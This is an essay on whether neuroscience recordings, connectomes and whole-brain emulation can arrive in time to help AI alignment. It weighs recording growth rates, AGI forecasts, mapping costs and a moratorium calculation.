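Even if researchers could record every neuron, they might not understand what they saw. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this by applying standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. They simulated the chip running three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They knew all the wiring and could record every transistor at every moment, without noise.

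Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. For nearly half of the transistors, this made no visible difference. For about as many, it stopped all three games, and for a few, it stopped only one. Each of those few performs an elementary operation that the other games happened not to need, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake. Other transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, which resembles the tuning curve of a visual neuron but doesn't explain how the chip draws a picture. A search for common patterns of activity picked out the chip's clock and the signals for reading and writing memory. None of the methods revealed how the chip is organised into parts that store numbers, add them and carry out instructions in order. They concluded that better theories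 and methods of analysis were at least as necessary as more data.

Methods that fail on the chip might still work on a brain. Engineers designed the chip, its transistors are nearly all alike, and one fault can stop everything, whereas brains evolved, contain many types of cell and usually tolerate the loss of a single neuron. But neuroscientists have not shown that their methods give the right answer on any complex system.

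The experiments were also cruder than those in good neuroscience. A careful investigator would feed the chip simple inputs, change one thing at a time and test specific ideas about what each part does, rather than start with three whole games. On this view, the study lacked well-designed experiments rather than theory, but it is still evidence against the hope that understanding will emerge from a large enough recording.

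The chip also shows that copying a system can be easier than understanding it. Enthusiasts photographed the chip, traced its circuits and built a simulation, which ran the games correctly because they knew how a transistor behaves. Whole-brain emulation relies on the same idea. Copying the brain is not enough to extract a principle of robust vision or cooperation from it, because that requires an explanation.

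### Why a known wiring map has not produced a working worm

The worm *C. elegans* is the closest thing in biology to the fully observed chip. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, no model faithfully reproduces the worm's behaviour from the interactions between its neurons.

Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, explain why the map was not enough. (Körding also worked on the 2011 survey and the microprocessor study.) Transistors come in a few types with known behaviour, but each neuron has many properties that a wiring map does not show. Researchers have since measured which genes the worm's cells use, recorded activity across its nervous system and stimulated single neurons. These data sets are still too small for a model of the whole worm, and they are hard to combine because they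 come from different animals.

Recording alone also can't establish whether one neuron drives another. If neuron A tends to fire just before neuron B, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. The direct way to test this is to activate A and see what B does. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues did this in the worm's head, activating neurons one at a time with light while imaging the others. They measured the effects for more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, which neither a perfect wiring map nor a passive recording would have shown directly. Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance, outside the synapses.

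Boyden and Körding propose combining all these measurements in the same animals. Researchers would activate a worm's neurons singly and in groups while imaging the rest. They would then preserve the worm, expand its tissue, and map its neural connections and molecules under a microscope. They would repeat this with many worms and build a model from the results. To test the model, they could remove a particular ion channel from both the model and a living worm and compare what happens.

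The plan is realistic because the tools for each step already work at the scale of a worm, but it remains a proposal. Boyden and Körding hope to extend it to zebrafish, mice and perhaps people. But activating every neuron once, for one second each, would take about five minutes in a worm and two to three years in a mouse, and testing pairs of neurons for combined effects would take far longer. In larger animals, researchers will have to choose which neurons to activate, and a good model can help. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) uses a model in this way to guide electrical stimulation of primate brains.

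### Alignment questions that recordings have not reached

The classifier experiments all concern vision, but researchers have begun to use brain data in speech models too. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) describes adjusting such models to match the brain responses of several people listening to speech, which also made the models better at tasks that depend on meaning. But those responses came from fMRI, so this kind of progress does not depend on how many neurons researchers can record.

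None of this work deals with the social instincts that Zador and Minai hope to borrow, or with how a brain represents fairness, honesty or concern for others. Larger recordings of the usual kind would not help much, because the biggest ones come from the cortex of head-fixed mice, and much of the circuitry for fighting, mating and parental care lies in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Researchers could learn more about social instincts by recording a few hundred neurons there, in two mice free to interact, than by recording a million in the cortex of a mouse watching a screen.

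Values are also harder to test than vision. Researchers can score an image classifier because they know what is in each picture, but they have no comparable score for whether a network has learned to care about others. Nor do they agree on what pattern of neural activity would correspond to caring. Without such an account, they would not know which activity to copy, and they could easily repeat the "Donkey Kong transistor" mistake by assuming that neurons active during cooperation cause it.

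The missing pieces therefore differ by project. Work on robust vision needs recordings from later visual areas, responses to adversarial images and a theory of why biological vision resists them. Work on social instincts and values needs recordings from different brain areas in less restrained animals, causal experiments and a much clearer idea of what to look for. Emulation most clearly needs recordings of more neurons, but work on the worm suggests that even a complete recording would have to be combined with experiments that change neural activity.

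## The argument that recording will come too late, premise by premise

The argument that recordings will come too late starts from two growth rates. It also relies on assumptions that growth rates cannot support, namely that today's recordings are too small to be useful and that findings lose their value once advanced AI exists. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Findings useful for alignment need far larger recordings than today's.
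2. Recording will keep to its historical pace.
3. Advanced AI will arrive before recordings reach the necessary scale.
4. Findings that come after advanced AI cannot help.

The argument works against a project only if all four premises hold for it. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a 41% chance (0.8⁴).

### Whether useful findings need far larger recordings

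Whole-brain emulation is the best example for this premise. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that recording every neuron in a human brain would yield 17.2 trillion samples a second, or 200 for each of its 86 billion neurons. The best zebrafish recording yields 3.8 million samples a second, about 4.5 million times fewer.

The most valuable projects may also be the most demanding. In January 2023, 16 researchers met for two hours to discuss how neurotechnology could help with alignment. They sorted their ideas into six groups, including whole-brain emulation, enhancing human abilities, and brain-computer interfaces that would supply a reward signal for training AI. They rated each group for impact, feasibility, cost and development time. Ideas rated high for impact tended to be rated low for feasibility and to need the longest development. *NeuroAI for AI safety* reports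 that emulation was rated as potentially having the highest impact and the lowest feasibility.

These ratings are quick impressions from a small group. Participants rated each idea's impact assuming it would succeed, and ignored how long it would take. A high rating therefore doesn't indicate whether the idea would work in time.

The main objection to this premise is that recording a sample of neurons may be enough. The roadmap accepts that recording every neuron will not become feasible "over relevant AI safety timelines", and proposes recording some neurons and inferring the activity of the rest. This should work if brain activity contains far fewer independent patterns than there are neurons, which seems to be true, although estimates of the number of patterns in mice vary a hundredfold. Building a digital twin of one visual area takes hours of recording, but does not require a record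 number of neurons. Researchers could reduce the recording time by choosing more informative images, or by using each neuron's responses so far to decide which image to show next.

A good deal of neural data already exists. The roadmap counts about 100,000 hours of it in free online archives. This includes 3.3 million neuron-hours (one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for an hour) of single-neuron recordings from animals, about 21 times as much as the nine-minute recording of a million neurons in mouse cortex. But the data lack variety. In the main archive for single-neuron recordings, the ten largest data sets hold more than 94% of the neuron-hours, and nearly all of those ten come from zebrafish and mice.

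Urai and colleagues ask whether understanding the nervous system requires whole-brain recordings. They suggest testing this in worms, zebrafish and hydra, a small freshwater animal, by recording nearly all the neurons and checking what is lost when some are left out. If little is lost, researchers may not need complete recordings of large animals either.

Even for emulation, the number of recorded neurons may not be the main obstacle. A 2026 memo on the online forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, divides the work into scanning a brain's wiring and finding the rules by which its neurons respond and change. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds to seconds, but they know much less about how synapses change over hours and days as an animal learns. Without the rules for synaptic change, an emulation might behave plausibly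 for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. With slightly wrong rules, it might resemble the original person after long exposure to a drug.

Recording ten times as many neurons for an hour would not supply the missing rules. Researchers would have to follow individual synapses in a living brain for days, but the microscopes that can map synapses throughout a brain work only on dead tissue. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes instead, stimulating them, and preserving them at set times to see what has changed. It estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough.

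The first premise is therefore true of emulation, false of digital twins of visual areas, and hard to judge for work on values, where researchers do not yet know which activity to look for. Critics can fairly reply that the projects that need the least data have so far improved AI safety only slightly.

### Wiring maps in place of missing recordings

Researchers could also get around the first premise by mapping a brain's wiring and working out from the map what its neurons do. They make these maps, called connectomes, from preserved tissue, so they don't have to keep an animal alive, still or cool. They slice the brain or swell it with a gel, photograph it in fine detail, and use software to trace each neuron from image to image. Correcting the software's mistakes by hand has been the most expensive step.

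Costs are falling quickly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, which estimated that a mouse map would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human corrections $7 billion to $21 billion. He now thinks that about five years and $100 million could be enough, thanks to three advances:

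- Expansion microscopy swells tissue to about 20 times its normal size, so ordinary light can show details that used to require electron microscopes.
- Protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour, which makes it easier to trace.
- PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, corrects traced neurons automatically.

A map of the human brain is much less certain. *NeuroAI for AI safety* suggests that one could be possible in under ten years for less than $1 billion, but only if new optical methods succeed. Its extrapolated cost for electron microscopy is $20 trillion to $59 trillion. The LessWrong memo puts the cost at perhaps $4 billion with an optimised version of today's expansion microscopy. It calls a scan of a whole human brain very unlikely before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at every kind of thinking.

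A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs, or how quickly. The roadmap calls measuring this in every cell of one brain "impractical to impossible". It proposes measuring a sample of cells of each type, then using machine learning to estimate the properties of the rest from their shape and molecules. Recordings would still be necessary, but they wouldn't have to cover the whole brain.

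Work on the fruit fly is somewhat encouraging. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published a model based on the wiring of all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain. They fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. The results matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming. But Schons points out that the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and that the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

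Zanichelli and colleagues think that inferring function from structure is still an unsolved problem. Most wiring maps lack the molecular details that affect how a neuron behaves, and researchers rarely have both a map and recordings from the same animal. In the worm, signals often travel differently than researchers would predict from the wiring. Maps could reduce the number of neurons researchers need to record, but they cannot yet replace recordings.

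One commenter discussing the LessWrong post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agrees with it but makes an exception for whole-brain wiring maps. The commenter is especially enthusiastic about certain mapping projects as a way to reduce risks from AI.

### Whether recording will keep to its historical pace

The long history of the trend is the best evidence for this premise. The electrode trend already reflects decades of inventions, so another good invention may only keep the trend going. Urai and colleagues extrapolated from past growth and concluded that recording every neuron in a mouse could be two decades to a century away.

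The memo argues that emulation research is too small to absorb a billion dollars quickly, because hiring and training people and building laboratories take years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. According to the memo, investing in emulation now would bring almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away.

AI could speed up some of the work, such as sorting spikes, tracing neurons or designing better indicators, but it cannot make an animal recover from surgery faster. In a passage that the memo quotes, Schons writes that "Brain emulation is fundamentally not a digital process", and that chemistry and physics determine the speed of its slowest steps.

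New recording methods for people face delays similar to those for new drugs, whereas experiments in mice can move faster. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind spun off the drug company Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to commercialize its AI for biology. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reports that the company has raised about $2.7 billion from outside investors. Yet it planned to file its first application for a human trial only by the end of 2026, five years after it was founded. That is slow compared with AI, though it may be quick for a drug company.

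The objection to this premise is that recording has no single historical pace. The number of neurons recorded with calcium imaging has doubled more than three times as fast as the number recorded with electrodes. Meshulam and Bialek hope that microscopes will eventually record every spike from thousands to millions of neurons, combining the precision of electrodes with the reach of imaging. They also expect researchers to record nearly every neuron in larger and larger volumes, instead of scattering their measurements across the brain.

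Funding is also low enough that a large increase could matter. The memo's estimates of global spending on basic neuroscience range from $0.5 billion to $4 billion a year, depending on what is counted, while investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion. The historical pace is still a reasonable forecast for the next few years, but it is much less reliable over 20 years, because a determined funder would have time to build the necessary laboratories and instruments.

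Growth in the neuron count could also slow or stall while recordings become more useful to neuroscientists. The roadmap predicts that as imaging approaches whole-brain coverage, researchers will work on getting clearer signals instead of recording more neurons.

### Whether advanced AI will come first

In October 2026, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI within two to three years. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis had said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June that it would take three to five years, give or take a year at most.

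The LessWrong memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, by 2046, and probably within five to ten, between 2031 and 2036. Hassabis knows more about unreleased models, but he runs a company that benefits from confidence in its products. Neither forecast is precise enough to plan around, so a sensible funder would consider the whole range.

The date of AGI can't be predicted from the growth of training compute, because nobody knows how much compute AGI requires. If the best estimate of that amount were uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the date would be uncertain by 4.3 years if compute grew fivefold a year. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as fast as new chip capacity is growing, the date would be uncertain by 7.5 years.

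Comparing AI with the brain doesn't narrow this down much. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ operations a second could be enough to match the brain's work. The memo's own estimate for a detailed simulation is up to 1,000 times higher. Both figures are for the compute needed to run a brain-like system, which is different from the compute needed to train one.

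Forecasts also change for reasons other than compute. In April, Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck. Between June and October, the middle of his forecast range for AGI fell from four years away to two and a half, though only about four months had passed. Compute did not start growing much faster over the summer, so he must have changed his mind about something else, such as how much AGI requires or how quickly methods are improving.

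The table shows how much recordings would grow over three, ten and 20 years. Three years is the upper end of Hassabis's forecast, and the other two periods come from the memo.

| Recording method and doubling time | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, trend since the 1950s (7.4 years) | 1.3-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Electrodes, trend since 1990 (5.2 years) | 1.5-fold | 3.8-fold | 14-fold |
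| Electrodes, pace the roadmap considers feasible with enough funding (2 years) | 2.8-fold | 32-fold | About 1,000-fold |
| Calcium imaging (1.6 years) | 3.7-fold | 76-fold | About 5,800-fold |

If AGI is three years away, the choice of growth trend hardly matters for electrodes. A record of 5,000 neurons would grow to about 7,500 at the recent pace. If funders achieved a two-year doubling time immediately, which is very optimistic, it would reach about 14,000. Neither would be enough for a project that needs 50,000 neurons.

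Funding makes a large difference over ten years. The same record would grow to about 19,000 neurons at the recent pace and 160,000 if it doubled every two years. A tenfold increase would take 17 years at the recent pace but less than seven at the faster one. The case for investing in better electrodes is therefore strongest for someone who expects AGI in roughly seven to 17 years.

The 20-year figure for imaging should not be taken literally. Starting from a million neurons, 5,800-fold growth would give 5.8 billion, about 58 times as many as a mouse has. Mouse recordings would have to stop growing long before then, and imaging single neurons in people is not currently possible.

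Emulation would probably come too late under either AGI forecast. Schons optimistically estimates that the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain could arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, if researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons. A human emulation could follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50. The memo's author broadly agrees, and adds that these emulations would probably be unable to learn and would represent a generic brain, not a particular person's.

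The third premise is much weaker for projects that can use recordings of today's size, because they don't have to wait for neuron counts to grow. They still need time to collect data, analyse them and turn the results into something AI developers can use, and three years is short even for that.

### Whether late findings could still help

The strongest case for the fourth premise is the memo's analysis of how soon a human emulation could follow if AGI arrived tomorrow and took over all the work that doesn't require physical experiments. Three stages would remain, carried out mostly one after another.

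| Stage | Estimated time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature |
| Testing the method on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks to months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Preparing, staining and imaging the tissue |

According to the memo, six months might be enough with about $10 billion and success at the first attempt, but more than a year is more realistic. By then, developers might already have made the most important decisions about how to build and control advanced AI.

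An emulation would also be expensive to run, needing about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and costing about $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, the equivalent of one hour of human work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. According to the memo, it is doubtful that anyone would pay this much to have emulated people oversee AI, or that an emulation would reveal much about human values that developers couldn't learn more cheaply from language models or by asking people.

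Schons first took up emulation mainly because he hoped it would make AI safer. AI is developing so fast that he too is now less sure it will, and he puts more weight on other benefits, such as testing ideas about mental illness on a computer before trying them in a living brain.

However, the memo's timetable is for a finished emulation. Its author accepts that any useful insights into the brain's reward circuits, or into how people form values, would come long before then. A finding of that kind might take only a few good experiments.

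A slowdown in AI development could also give neuroscientists more time. Participants in the 2023 workshop listed it among their options, but recognised that it would require cooperation against strong financial and personal incentives. Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that rushing to pass laws before people understand the technology would almost inevitably produce bad regulation, which he considers worse than none. A long pause is possible, but counting on one would be unwise.

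The memo estimates what early investment in emulation would be worth if governments did agree to a global moratorium. Suppose an emulation takes *T* months to build, and the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing in any month. If early investment saves Δ months, it makes a difference only if the moratorium collapses during the time saved. For a small saving, the chance of that is about

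hΔ × e^(−hT).

This chance is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(eT). The memo assumes that the work takes 12 months and that spending $100 million beforehand would save 0.3 months, or about nine days. The chance is then at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%, and the author uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure.

The author then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that politics would allow a moratorium, and a reduction of ten percentage points in the risk of an existential catastrophe if everything worked. Multiplying these together gives

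0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

so $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

Most of these inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the estimate of nine days saved. The author expects such a small saving because the hardest steps need AI that is close to AGI, and because later AI would redo most of the earlier work. If early research saved six months instead, the moratorium would have up to a 25% chance of collapsing during that time. The calculation also leaves out the value of anything researchers learned along the way, so although it is a good argument against funding emulation in the hope of a finished product, it is a weak one against neuroscience in general.

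Late findings could also help with later AI systems, since the first AGI is unlikely to be the last model anyone trains and its successors will need aligning too. The memo deliberately covers only the initial transition to AGI and superintelligence, and leaves open whether emulations could be useful afterwards, for example as a reference for human values.

This reply holds only if people can still change how developers train AI, because a finding about cooperation is useless once an uncontrollable system exists. The finding must also add something that the AI of the time could not easily discover itself. If AI can do most of the analysis and theory by then, today's work on them will lose much of its value.

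Data from living brains may keep their value better, because even very capable AI would have to wait for animals to learn and neurons to grow. Recordings collected now could save some of that time, but only if they contain what later researchers need. According to the memo, a complete wiring map of a mouse's brain would likewise be of little use without the right molecular information. This favours recording a wide variety of behaviour and brain areas over setting another record for the number of neurons.
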